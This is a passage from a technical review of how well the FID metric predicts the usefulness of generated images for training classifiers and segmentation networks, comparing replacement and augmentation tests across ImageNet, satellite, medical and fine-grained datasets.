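The paper gives the correlation between FID and accuracy over these settings as 0.16, and treats this as evidence that FID is a poor predictor. Recalculating the correlation from the eight rows gives about −0.16 (this and the other recalculated figures below are the writer's own). Lower FID is better, so perfect agreement would normally be −1, but the paper may have flipped the sign so that a positive number means agreement. It also gives a correlation of −0.86 for the Inception Score, an older metric for which higher is better, and recalculating that one gives the same number.

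Whatever its sign, a correlation of 0.16 is very weak, almost entirely because of the row for truncation 2.0. Without that row, the correlation is about −0.88.

At truncation 2.0, FID is at its worst but accuracy is the second highest in the table. Ordinary correlation gives a lot of weight to a point that far from the rest. Kendall's tau gives it less because it uses only the rank order. FID orders 20 of the 28 pairs of settings correctly, so tau is 0.43 with the sign flipped. Without truncation 2.0, FID orders 19 of 21 pairs correctly, and tau is 0.81.

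The last row belongs in the comparison because truncation 2.0 is a setting that people can use, and it makes better training data than the setting with the best FID. The row also shows where FID goes wrong. As truncation rises from 0.20 to 1.00, the images become more varied, and FID and accuracy improve together. Beyond 1.00, the images keep getting more varied but look worse. The classifier still gains from the variety up to 1.50 and loses little accuracy at 2.00, while FID gets much worse.

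Someone who tuned BigGAN-deep by FID would choose truncation 1.00 and lose 3.6 points of accuracy compared with 1.50. That loss is tolerable, but using FID to choose between BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2 is much worse. All eight settings of BigGAN-deep have a better FID than VQ-VAE-2, including truncation 0.20, whose images trained a classifier that was right about 5% of the time. The claim that FID has "very little correlation" with CAS is still too broad, because FID ordered most settings of one generator well, even though it failed badly at comparing different kinds of generator.

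### Tuning newer generators by FID

Diffusion models have since overtaken BigGAN-deep, and a similar pattern appears when researchers tune them. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) further trained Imagen, a large text-to-image diffusion model from Google, on ImageNet. They then measured FID and CAS under different image-generation settings and described the two as "highly correlated". For the part of Imagen that produces the first small image, a guidance value of 1.25 gave both the best FID and the best CAS.

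This is good evidence that FID can be used to tune a diffusion model, but the search favored FID. Before varying guidance and measuring CAS, Azizi and colleagues had used FID to choose the number of denoising steps and another sampling setting for that part, as well as which saved copy of the model to keep. The search could therefore have missed a setting with a poor FID and a high CAS, like the one found for BigGAN-deep at truncation 2.0.

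A much smaller comparison on medical scans supports the same conclusion. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) trained two versions of one diffusion model on medical scans, one from scratch and one starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The second had the better FID, 40.81 against 72.67. Its images also trained the better classifier of 19 diseases and other findings, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 at best) of 0.47 against 0.43. Real scans gave 0.72. With only two generators, a random guess would rank them correctly half the time. Starting from the ImageNet network also lowered FID by 44% but closed only about a seventh of the F1 gap between training on generated scans and training on real ones.

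How useful FID is for tuning may also depend on the class. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, generated 275,472 images of seven types of skin lesion with a diffusion model, using 16 combinations of training length and guidance. They trained a classifier only on 8,012 images drawn at random from the combination with the best FID, repeated this for 30 draws in total, and compared the results with classifiers trained on random samples from the whole pool. They also used 15 other metrics to choose images in the same way.

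For vascular lesions, selecting by FID gave the best classifier of all 16 metrics. For dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, it was no better than random sampling. An average over all seven types would have hidden this difference. But these are the two rarest types. Judging by the class proportions, the real images used for scoring included only about 28 vascular lesions and 23 dermatofibromas. Repeating the draw 30 times reduces the effect of which generated images were picked, but doesn't make up for the small number of real images.

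The combination selected using FID also produced the images closest to the real training photographs. This is concerning because neither FID nor the replacement test can detect copying. Kumarasinghe and colleagues therefore measure this closeness separately.

### Comparing different kinds of generator again

Several papers have reported both FID and CAS for newer ImageNet generators, so we can check whether FID still fails when comparing different kinds of generator. *Cascaded Diffusion Models for High Fidelity Image Generation* (2021) introduced CDM, a chain of diffusion models that produce larger and larger images. *MaskGIT* (2022) introduced a generator that starts with a blank grid of image codes and fills in many of them at each step. The paper also tested VQGAN, which predicts the codes one at a time. The table lists their results at 256 pixels with those for Imagen and the two earlier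 generators.

| Generator | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, trained further on ImageNet | 1.76 | 64.96% |
| CDM | 4.88 | 63.02% |
| MaskGIT | 6.18 | 63.14% |
| BigGAN-deep | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQGAN | 18.65 | 53.10% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.83% |

FID orders 11 of the 15 pairs correctly, which gives a tau of 0.47. Its only large errors are on the two pairs that include BigGAN-deep. The other two errors, CDM with MaskGIT and VQGAN with VQ-VAE-2, are on pairs that differ by less than two points of accuracy. Differences that small mean little here because the results come from different laboratories. For example, the MaskGIT team altered its training images in more ways than Ravuri and Vinyals did, and got 76.6% accuracy from real images compared with their 73.09%.

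The newer results support FID more than the original ones did. The three generators with the best FIDs are also the three most useful for training, and FID's main error is ranking one GAN too high. Stein and colleagues' comparison with human judgement also suggested that FID overrates GANs.

Lack of variety may explain some of BigGAN-deep's low accuracy, but not all of it. *MaskGIT* also reports recall, which estimates how much of the variety in the real images a generator covers. BigGAN-deep scored 0.28 and VQ-VAE-2 0.57, which is consistent with low variety reducing accuracy. But VQGAN scored only 0.26, and a classifier trained on its images was still about ten points more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's.

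A good FID also doesn't fully explain how useful images are for training. Azizi and colleagues added Imagen's last stage, which enlarges the images to 1,024 pixels, and then shrank the results back to 256 pixels before training. Accuracy rose from 64.96% to 69.24%, even though the classifier was trained on images of the same size. They suggest that the larger images capture more useful structure, but leave the question open.

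### Text-to-image models

These ImageNet generators were all trained on ImageNet, but many people now prompt an off-the-shelf text-to-image model for images of each class. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such models released between 2022 and 2025. They chose 200 ImageNet classes and had each model generate 500 images per class, using the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 images and tested it on real photographs.

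Newer models generally made worse training data. The oldest of the 13, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gave the highest accuracy, and the newest, Qwen-Image, gave the lowest. The decline was not steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0, from 2024, gave 39.4%, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, gave 30.5%. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained object detectors and segmentation networks on images from five of the models and found much the same trend.

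| Training images | Release | Classification accuracy | Detection score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | | 73.0% | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 3.1 | 12.6 |

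The detection score is average precision, which depends on how many objects the detector finds and how well its boxes fit them. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. Both run from 0 to 100. These two tests isolate the effect of the generated images less well than the classification test does, because the networks started from a ResNet-50 already trained on real ImageNet photographs, and another model, SAM3, drew the boxes and outlines for both the generated and the real images. Qwen-Image's scores are low even though its detector started from a network trained on real photographs.

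The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was right 97.9% of the time on new pictures from Qwen-Image but only 9.9% on real photographs, so failed training doesn't explain the decline. The classifier had learned to recognise a narrow version of each class. Newer models tended to show the object clearly in the centre of the frame, against a blurred or plain background.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this narrowing with density and coverage, using features from CLIP. Density counts how many generated images fall close to real ones. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. A generator that makes many similar, realistic pictures gets high density and low coverage, and many of the models that did badly in the replacement test fit this description. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Sana were low on both, which suggests their images had a different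 style from the photographs.

They also tested whether compression caused the low accuracy, since these models, like VQ-VAE-2, work on compressed images. Compressing and restoring real photographs reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor and to 70.6% with Flux's. These drops are nearly equal, so the compressors can't explain why Flux-dev's images gave an accuracy 26 points lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

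The prompt made a large difference. In a second round, Adamkiewicz and colleagues added captions to the class names. A language model wrote a caption of two or three sentences for each real training photograph, describing the background, the foreground and the visible objects. Coverage and accuracy rose, especially for the models that had done badly with class names alone. Newer models follow prompts closely, so they seem to produce the same typical picture each time from a bare class name, but 500 different scenes from 500 different captions. The captions did little to improve fine texture, which remained much less useful for classification than the overall shapes.

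A replacement test of a text-to-image model therefore also tests its prompts. The ranking from class names is the relevant one for someone who has only class names. The captions are a best case because they required the real photographs that the generated images were meant to replace. Sampling settings may also matter. All the models except the fast "turbo" versions used 50 steps, and guidance was 2.0, which may suit some models better than others.

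Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared accuracy with GenEval and CLIPScore rather than FID. GenEval checks whether a picture has the objects, colours, counts and positions that the prompt asked for, and CLIPScore measures how well the whole picture matches its prompt. With class names as prompts, models that scored higher on these metrics made worse training data. This is only indirect evidence about FID. GenEval and CLIPScore score each picture against its prompt, so a model can improve on both while its pictures become more alike. FID also penalises a loss of variety, so it might have ranked these 13 models much better. One reason to doubt this is that FID ranked BigGAN-deep above VQ-VAE-2, even though BigGAN-deep's images also covered little of the variety in ImageNet.

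## Testing FID by adding generated images to real ones

Most people who generate training images want to add them to real images they already have. The replacement test can mislead them, because it penalises a generator for leaving out things that their real images already show.

The narrow generator from the one-feature example puts only about 2% of its images in a range that holds about 31% of real ones. If a researcher mixes its images with an equal number of real ones, about 17% of the training set falls in that range, and every real example is still there. The narrowness now matters much less, and the benefit of adding the images depends on whether they contain anything useful that the real ones lack.

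An exact copy of the real training set, by contrast, would do as well as the originals in a replacement test, but adding it to them would give a classifier no new information.

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, describe the trade-off mathematically. Suppose a researcher adds α generated images for every real one, starting from N real images. Kua and Song prove an upper limit on how far the resulting classifier's error can exceed the lowest error possible for a classifier of its type. Two terms in that limit pull in opposite directions as α grows:

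- The cost is 2α/(1 + α) times D, the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
- The benefit comes from a sampling-error term proportional to 1/√((1 + α)N), which shrinks as the training set gets bigger.

With one generated image per real one, the limit includes D in full, and the sampling term shrinks by 29%. When there are many real images (large N), that term is already small, so even a small D can outweigh the reduction. The limit also contains other terms and unspecified constant factors, so it doesn't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall in a particular case.

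Kua and Song also point out that adding generated data can't reduce the error below the lowest possible for that type of classifier, so a classifier already near that limit can't improve much, however good the generator is.

### Baselines and equal training

The augmentation test starts with a model trained only on real images. The researcher then adds a fixed number of images from one generator to the training set, trains a new model from scratch, and tests both models on the same held-out real images. The difference in performance is the gain from that generator. Repeating this for every generator, with the same augmentation ratio (the number of generated images as a percentage of the real ones), gives a ranking to compare with FID's.

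If a researcher doubles the number of training images and keeps the number of passes through them the same, the model takes twice as many training steps and may improve for that reason alone. Michaeli and Fried (2024), in *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation*, avoid this by keeping the length of each pass constant. Each time a real image comes up in training, they replace it, with a fixed probability, with a generated version.

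Transforming real images is a simpler alternative to generating new ones, and researchers have long flipped, cropped and rotated them to extend their training data. For each mixture, Kua and Song trained another classifier with transformed real images in place of the generated ones, adding the same number so that both classifiers trained for the same number of steps. The transformed images achieved most of the largest gains that the generated images did, without a generator. *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026) uses an even simpler control, comparing generated pictures with randomly duplicated real ones as ways to bring rare classes of plankton up to 100 images each.

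Leaving out a comparison with standard augmentation can make a generator look better than it is. On photographs of aircraft models, Michaeli and Fried got 81.4% accuracy with no augmentation, 84.1% with their generated images, and 84.9% with standard flips, crops and colour changes. Using both gave 86.6%, so the generated images added 1.7 percentage points on top of standard augmentation, compared with 2.7 on their own.

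### The Naive Augmentation Score

In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals ran the augmentation test on ImageNet alongside their replacement test, and called the result the Naive Augmentation Score (NAS). They enlarged the training set by 25%, 50% or 100% with images from each generator. The classifier trained on real images alone had the correct class among its first five choices for 92.97% of test images (its top-5 accuracy).

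Adding generated images to the real ones almost always lowered the classifier's accuracy. The exceptions were images from BigGAN-deep at some of its lowest truncation values, which raised accuracy by about 0.2 points. These images had the least variety and had been close to useless in the replacement test. VQ-VAE-2 had beaten BigGAN-deep by 12 points in that test but did worse than BigGAN-deep in this one.

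Ravuri and Vinyals suggest that added images help only if they differ enough from the real photographs, and do harm if their quality is poor. The real photographs already supply the variety that low-truncation images lack.

The 0.2-point gain may not be real, though, because it is smaller than the variation of up to 0.4 points between training set-ups. Low-truncation images may simply be harmless, because they resemble the most typical photographs in each class.

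They conclude that FID does not predict NAS. This is clearly right among BigGAN-deep's settings. FID was best, at 7.42, for truncation 1.00, whose images reduced accuracy, and it was between 14 and 21 for the three lowest truncation values. But FID did better at comparing BigGAN-deep with VQ-VAE-2. It rates BigGAN-deep as far better, which is wrong when the generated images replace real ones but right when they are added to them.

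FID also did reasonably well when the generators differed greatly in quality. Kua and Song trained four generators on each of six datasets and added their images to the training sets of four types of classifier. One generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns random numbers into an image in a single pass and tends to produce blurry results. The others were two diffusion models and a flow-matching model, which also turns noise into an image gradually. On CIFAR-10, the VAE had an FID of 113.9 and the others had at most 11.0. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, images from each of the other three generators helped more than the VAE's with every classifier and augmentation ratio.

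On two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), the VAE's FID was again at least 2.5 times any other model's. But all the gains were close to zero, and on MNIST the two diffusion models did slightly worse than the VAE. Classifiers trained on real MNIST images are almost perfect, so a better generator could hardly improve them.

### Replacement and augmentation on the same satellite images

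*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* ran both tests on one collection of images and also asked people to rate them. The task was to label every pixel of a satellite image with one of seven kinds of land cover, such as trees, crops or water. The real training set had 80,192 images of Türkiye.

One of the study's generators, StyleGAN3, created images without a land-cover map as input, and a segmentation network trained on real images then produced maps for them. Another, a conditional GAN, generated images to match real land-cover maps. For each training set, the study trained segmentation networks of six designs and averaged their F1 scores on real images.

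| Training images | Number of images | FID | Realism rating (1–5) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80,192 | 2.09 | 3.54 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| StyleGAN3, selected for diversity | 100,000 | 16.68 | 3.28 | 74.8 ± 0.2 |
| StyleGAN3, all | 300,000 | 16.85 | 3.43 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |
| Conditional GAN | 80,192 | 72.23 | 2.96 | 54.3 ± 0.7 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 | 380,192 | 12.12 | 3.49 | 77.7 ± 0.3 |
| Real + StyleGAN3 + conditional GAN | 460,384 | 13.19 | 3.31 | 77.2 ± 0.4 |
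| Real + conditional GAN | 160,384 | 21.27 | 3.25 | 77.6 ± 0.7 |

The study concludes that usefulness for the task is "decoupled" from both FID and human ratings. Its main example is the conditional GAN, whose images have the worst FID and produce the worst networks when used alone for training. Yet networks trained on real data plus these images do better than networks trained on real data alone.

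The table can also be read more favorably to FID (the counts and comparisons here are the writer's own). FID and F1 rank the four rows without mixing in the same order. The large FID gap between the StyleGAN3 sets and the conditional GAN corresponds to a gap of about 20 points in F1.

The order of the two StyleGAN3 sets is doubtful because their FIDs differ by only 0.17 and the published F1 scores conflict. *Grounding Synthetic Data Generation With Vision and Language Models* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports 73.2% for 100,000 StyleGAN3 images and 74.8% for 300,000, the reverse of the later table. If the earlier paper is right, FID ranks this pair in the wrong order, and the larger set probably did better because of its size. FID ranks the other five pairs correctly either way.

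FID looks much worse when the comparison includes mixtures of real and generated images. Across the real set and the three mixtures, FID orders only two of the six pairs correctly, a Kendall's tau of −0.33. Three of the four errors involve the real set. These were bound to happen if augmentation worked, because the study computed FID on each whole mixture, and adding generated images to real ones moves the set away from the real distribution. The real set alone will therefore almost always get the best FID, which makes FID useless for deciding whether to augment. However, someone who has already decided to augment only needs to compare the mixtures with each other.

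FID gets two of the three pairs of mixtures right, but their F1 scores differ by no more than half a point, about the size of the reported spread. That spread measures variation in F1 across the six network designs, so it doesn't show how much F1 would change if the researchers retrained the same network.

Çağlar and Temizel list the score of each of the six networks. Adding StyleGAN3 images improved all six, and adding the conditional GAN's images improved five. Three networks did better with StyleGAN3's images and three with the conditional GAN's, so the results don't show that either addition was better, even though one generator's FID is more than four times the other's.

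Such poor images did no harm, possibly because a network can tell them apart from real ones. If so, they needn't change what it predicts for real images, much like the separable noise in Ravuri and Vinyals's counterexample. Another possible reason is that the poor images are paired with real land-cover maps, whereas StyleGAN3's maps include the mistakes of the network that produced them.

The reason they helped is less clear. The mixtures are two to six times as large as the real set, so the networks may have gained from longer training. The comparison also lacks an equally large set of flipped and cropped real images. The gains were largest for the more difficult types of land cover. F1 for shrubs, the hardest class, rose from 46.8% to about 49% with either generator's images, while F1 for trees rose by less than a point. When 100,000 StyleGAN3 images replaced the real ones, F1 fell by ten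 points for shrubs and by less than one for trees.

### What people saw in the satellite images

*Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* had 95 participants rate the realism of single images from 1 to 5, and 88 of them passed its attention checks. StyleGAN3's full set averaged 3.43, close to the 3.54 for real images of Türkiye and above the other three real collections, which averaged between 3.09 and 3.42. Nobody rated the mixtures. Their ratings in the table match unweighted averages of the ratings for their parts, so we can't learn much from them about how people would judge a mixed set.

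The ranking of the generators depended on what participants were asked. When they saw a real image and its land-cover map, they most often preferred the output of a version of Stable Diffusion trained on the same Turkish images, choosing it 39% of the time against 28% for the conditional GAN. When they saw single images with nothing to compare them to, they gave that version of Stable Diffusion the lowest realism rating, 2.51. A judgement of how well an image fits its map seems more relevant to training a segmentation network, but the study did not report segmentation results for networks trained on those images.

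Participants also saw pairs of images and judged whether both showed the same scene. One image in a pair might be an altered version of the other. The study made the same alterations to real test images and measured their FID.

| Alteration | Correct answers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 2.09 |
| Rotation | 94.1% | 36.51 |
| Perspective | 92.2% | 2.84 |
| Flip | 91.8% | 2.33 |
| Crop and resize | 90.4% | 2.28 |
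| Noise | 79.2% | 54.98 |
| All combined | 56.6% | 89.86 |

The study cites these results as evidence that FID is too sensitive to changes that don't bother people. They show this for rotation, but not for flips, crops or changes of perspective, which barely affected FID either. The two alterations that worsened FID the most were also the two that participants found most damaging.

A satellite image has no right way up, so a large FID penalty for rotation would be a serious defect. The paper suggests that networks trained on ImageNet are sensitive to orientation. But flipping hardly mattered, even though half of the possible orientations of a flipped image are just as unfamiliar to such a network. FID may instead be detecting blank corners, which appear when a square image is turned by up to 45 degrees unless the software fills them in. Recognising a scene is also a different task from judging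 realism, so people could ignore blank corners and still answer correctly.

Another result in the study suggests that Inception features carry useful information about satellite images. Networks trained on images of Europe scored 83.0% on other European images, 66.2% on images of California and Nevada, and 58.3% on images of South Korea. FID ranked the three test sets in the same order, at 0.36, 20.4 and 41.6, but people rated the Korean images most realistic. All of these images are real, so the result is evidence about how FID measures a change of region, but not direct evidence about generators.

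### Better results from images with a higher FID

A stronger case against FID comes from fine-grained classification, where the classes are very similar, such as different models of aircraft. Michaeli and Fried developed SaSPA for this task. It extracts the outlines from a real photograph and has a text-to-image model fill them in according to a new prompt, using another photograph of the same class as a guide to appearance. The result might be the same aircraft model in different weather. SaSPA then discards an image if CLIP doesn't recognise it as the right kind of object, or if an existing classifier doesn't rank the intended class among its top ten.

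Michaeli and Fried compared SaSPA with two methods that alter real photographs. Real Guidance alters them very slightly, and ALIA alters them more. They used the same classifier for all three methods and combined each method with the ordinary augmentation that worked best on the dataset. Accuracies are averages over three training runs, with FID in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary augmentation only | Real Guidance | ALIA | SaSPA |
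|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 84.9% | 84.8% (3.39) | 83.1% (4.59) | 86.6% (7.89) |
| Car parts | 72.6% | 73.1% (8.74) | 72.9% (13.96) | 76.2% (21.22) |
| Cars | 92.7% | 92.9% (9.08) | 92.6% (9.68) | 93.8% (18.21) |
| Birds | 82.5% | 82.8% (5.93) | 82.0% (10.88) | 83.2% (13.44) |

SaSPA has the worst FID and the best accuracy on all four datasets. Someone choosing by FID would pick Real Guidance each time, but it did about as well as ordinary augmentation alone. Real Guidance probably has a low FID because its images are nearly copies of the training photographs.

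Between Real Guidance and ALIA, which work in similar ways, the method with the lower FID gave the higher accuracy every time, so the results don't mean that a higher FID is better. Michaeli and Fried propose measuring how different each generated image looks from its original with LPIPS, a network-based measure. LPIPS correctly ranks SaSPA first, but it also ranks ALIA above Real Guidance, which is wrong on these four datasets. With only three methods, it's hard to tell how much of SaSPA's advantage comes from variety and how much from getting the class right.

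*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) deliberately made FID worse by restyling generated images to look like other pictures. In its clearest example, classifiers trained only on generated images for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, were most accurate when 80% of the images had been restyled and most robust to corrupted images when all of them had. FID was best at neither point. The generator stayed the same and only the share of restyled images changed, so differences between generators can't explain the result.

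### Better results from images with a lower FID

In *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric for Augmenting Small Dataset Retinal Image Segmentation*, Wallace, Heng and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite. Their task was to outline pockets of fluid in retinal scans, with only 650 scans for training. They trained several versions of one type of GAN to generate scans together with their outlines, and added these to the real scans. Because results varied between training runs, they trained at least 30 segmentation networks for every data point.

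In one experiment, they added growing numbers of images from three generated sets with different FIDs. Images from the set with the highest FID barely helped, however many they added. The middle set helped at first, but the benefit faded once the training set reached about 1,000 images. The set with the lowest FID helped most and kept helping for longest. (One sentence in the results section says that "low FID images" failed to help, but the abstract and the discussion of the same figure make it clear that these were the high-FID images.)

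In another experiment, they fixed the number of added images and compared more sets. They fitted four kinds of curve to the relationship between FID and the gain in Dice score: a flat line, a sloping line, a curve proportional to 1/FID, and a hump. The hump fitted the generated images best at all four amounts they tried, and it peaked at an FID between 93 and 109.

With 99% extra images, the fitted curve implies a gain in Dice score of about 0.057 at an FID of 95, compared with about 0.006 at 257 and about 0.03 at 57.5. So the paper's statement that more similar images are more effective holds only for FIDs above about 95. Wallace and colleagues think the GANs with the lowest FIDs had memorised some of their few training scans, so the images they generated added less new information.

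The left side of the hump is less certain than the right. Wallace and colleagues had few generated sets with a low FID, and they warn that occasional failed training runs affected their averages. The test set was also small, and only 28 of its 95 scans came from patients with the disease that causes the fluid. Because 650 real scans are far too few for a reliable FID, others can't use the position of the peak as a target.

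They also added scans altered by ordinary transformations, which mostly had much lower FIDs than the generated images. Flipped scans had an FID of 13.58, and very slightly blurred ones had 0.37. The generated images were still generally more effective. A low FID is least informative about the value of adding an image when that image is nearly a copy of a real scan, as a very slightly blurred one is.

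### Why the results differ

The retinal and fine-grained results are compatible if FID can be high or low for more than one reason. The worst retinal images had a high FID because the GAN generated poor scans. SaSPA's images had a higher FID than those of competing methods at least partly because they showed the right objects in new surroundings. BigGAN-deep's images at low truncation had a higher FID because they were too much alike. FID combines these differences into one number, but they have different effects on a classifier that is also trained on the real images.

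A low FID is just as ambiguous. The diffusion models in Kua and Song's CIFAR experiments had a low FID and were useful. Real Guidance had a low FID because it changed the images so little, and memorisation may have lowered the FID of the best-scoring retinal GANs. Unlike the replacement test, the augmentation test can separate these cases.

The generators also learned from different data. Wallace and colleagues' GANs learned only from the 650 scans already available to the segmentation network. SaSPA uses a text-to-image model trained on a vast outside collection, so it can supply backgrounds and lighting that the aircraft photographs lack. Kua and Song point to earlier work in which real images retrieved from such a collection helped at least as much as generated ones. Much of SaSPA's gain may therefore come from that outside knowledge, which helps the classifier but tends to increase FID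 by making the generated images less like the training photographs.

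## Choosing which generators to compare

FID can be high or low for different reasons, so a test's result depends on why its generators differ. A researcher can compare checkpoints of one model, one finished model at several sampling settings, or different kinds of model. People use FID for all three comparisons, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

### Checkpoints, sampling settings and kinds of model

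Checkpoints are the easiest generators to obtain, because a single training run supplies as many as the researcher saves. Comparing them tests whether FID can be used to decide when to stop training. However, many things change together during a run, including realism, variety and the amount of copying. If FID and the task score both drift over the run, they will correlate whatever the cause.

Ten checkpoints also provide much less evidence than ten independent generators, since they all come from the same random seed. When Dufour and colleagues trained their largest model with different seeds, the best run reached the worst run's final FID in half the training.

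Comparing sampling settings keeps the trained network fixed. Guidance affects variety much more than extra denoising steps do, so a test that varies only the number of steps provides little evidence about whether FID can be used to tune guidance.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues combined the two approaches, using four checkpoints at four guidance values. The last checkpoint without guidance had the best FID. Classifiers trained on its images had an F2 score (like F1, but with more weight on missed cases) of 0.511, averaged over all seven types of skin lesion, against 0.475 for random samples from all 16 combinations. The random samples are a weak baseline because they include images from a generator stopped early in training. Selecting by three other metrics that score whole sets of images led to two other combinations, which both gave F2 scores of about 0.485. The combination with the best FID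 was therefore the best of the three tested separately, but one of the other 13 might have been better.

Different kinds of model are the hardest to compare fairly, because they usually differ in size and training too. Kua and Song reduced this problem by using the same network for the two diffusion models and the flow-matching model, and by training all four generators for the same number of image updates on any given dataset. But they trained each generator only once on each full dataset, so differences in the results could come from chance variation in training as well as from the method. Because of this variation, Dufour and colleagues advise treating any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive, although their figure comes from one family of generators on ImageNet.

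A metric tends to look more reliable than it is when it is tested on only one kind of model, and research on machine translation suggests why. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) found that automatic scores followed human ratings much more closely when the systems were all versions of one translation model. The paper attributes this to similar systems making similar mistakes. Similarly, if FID overrates every GAN by about the same amount, the error cancels out when comparing two GANs but not when comparing a GAN with a diffusion model.

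### A wide or a narrow range of quality

The range of quality among the candidates can change the correlation even if the metric is no better or worse. Suppose a metric equals an image set's true usefulness plus an unrelated error. If usefulness has standard deviation s across the candidates and the error has standard deviation e, the correlation between the metric and usefulness is

s / √(s² + e²)

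When the standard deviation of the generators' downstream performance, s, is three times that of the metric's error, e, the correlation is 0.95. If the researcher drops the weaker generators until s is half of e, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the metric and the size of its error haven't changed.

A high correlation over a wide range of generator quality therefore shows that FID can distinguish bad generators from good ones. Someone choosing among good generators needs a test on good generators, and Betzalel and colleagues found FID least reliable for these.

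In evaluations of text generators, agreement also tends to be weaker among the best systems, with exceptions. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared automatic scores with human judgements for smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. On two datasets the correlation fell and eventually turned negative, while on another several metrics agreed better with human judgements among the best systems. For chatbots, *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) found that metrics agreed with one another much more closely across all systems than across the top ones.

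A single very poor system can produce a high correlation, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns. The VAE in Kua and Song's experiments could do this. An extreme candidate can also hide agreement between FID and the downstream task, as BigGAN-deep did at truncation 2.0. A sensible precaution is to include a wide range of candidates and report the correlation twice, once for all of them and once for the best few.

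### Using FID to pick the candidates

Researchers often use FID to choose the generators they then test it on. This does little harm if they pick candidates from across the whole range of FID before seeing any task scores. The correlation between FID and task performance is then measured on an artificially even spread of generators, but the selection doesn't bias the test for or against FID.

Keeping only the version of each generator with the best FID makes the test worse, because it narrows the range of FIDs and removes versions that might do better on the downstream task despite a worse FID. If Ravuri and Vinyals had kept only the BigGAN-deep setting with the best FID, they would not have found that another setting made better training data.

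*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) trained a separate GAN for each combination of tumour class and viewing plane, on as few as 310 images. It deliberately avoided choosing checkpoints by FID alone, and argues that choosing by low FID can favour generators whose images are sharp but too similar. It kept only checkpoints from the best tier each GAN reached. This is reasonable for producing training images, but it leaves few poor checkpoints for a test of FID.

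Laboratories tune generators by FID and publish the ones that score well, so some selection happens before a study begins. A generator that has a poor FID but makes excellent training data may never be available for comparison.

### Twenty-four generators of retinal images

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of selection in one study, *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, and reached one of the most negative conclusions about FID. The 24 candidates they compared were all checkpoints or settings of only three generators.

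Their first task was to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. The real training set had 2,616 photographs with glaucoma serious enough for referral and 78,537 without. To balance the two classes, they generated 75,921 glaucoma images for each candidate, about 29 for every real one. They then trained two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Swin-T, and averaged the two F1 scores for glaucoma on real test photographs. Without generated images, the classifiers scored 64.6% and 63.7%.

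Seventeen generators made images for this task. Ten were checkpoints of StyleGAN3, trained only on the glaucoma photographs and chosen so that their FIDs fell from 194 to 6. The other seven used Medfusion, a diffusion model designed for medical images, with 5 to 250 sampling steps.

The second task was to outline three layers of the retina in cross-sectional scans. Only 100 labelled scans were available, and half formed the test set. A standard diffusion model (DDPM) turned sketches of the layers into scans, so every generated scan came with its outline. Wu and colleagues used seven settings with 100 to 400 steps, generated 200 scans, and trained two segmentation networks, U²-Net and TransUNet. They call the 200 scans "the new training set". If that means the 50 real training scans were left out, this part was a replacement test rather than an augmentation test.

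They then measured FID again for all 24 candidates, this time against the real test images. The table shows Kendall's tau between FID and the average task score. Lower FID is better, so a tau of −1 would mean perfect agreement and 1 a complete reversal. The pair counts were calculated for this report from the published tau values.

| Candidates | FID, worst to best | Kendall's tau | Pairs FID ordered correctly |
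|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN3, ten checkpoints | 176.0 to 17.3 | 0.69 | 7 of 45 |
| Medfusion, seven step settings | 148.8 to 67.8 | −0.24 | 13 of 21 |
| DDPM, seven step settings | 212.7 to 126.4 | −0.14 | 12 of 21 |

For StyleGAN3, images from checkpoints with a worse FID generally produced better glaucoma classifiers (p < 0.01). For both diffusion models, a better FID went with slightly better task performance, but neither relation was statistically significant. With only seven settings, FID would have had to order at least 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to reach significance. Kendall's tau also doesn't show how large the differences in task performance were.

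### Seven metrics that agreed

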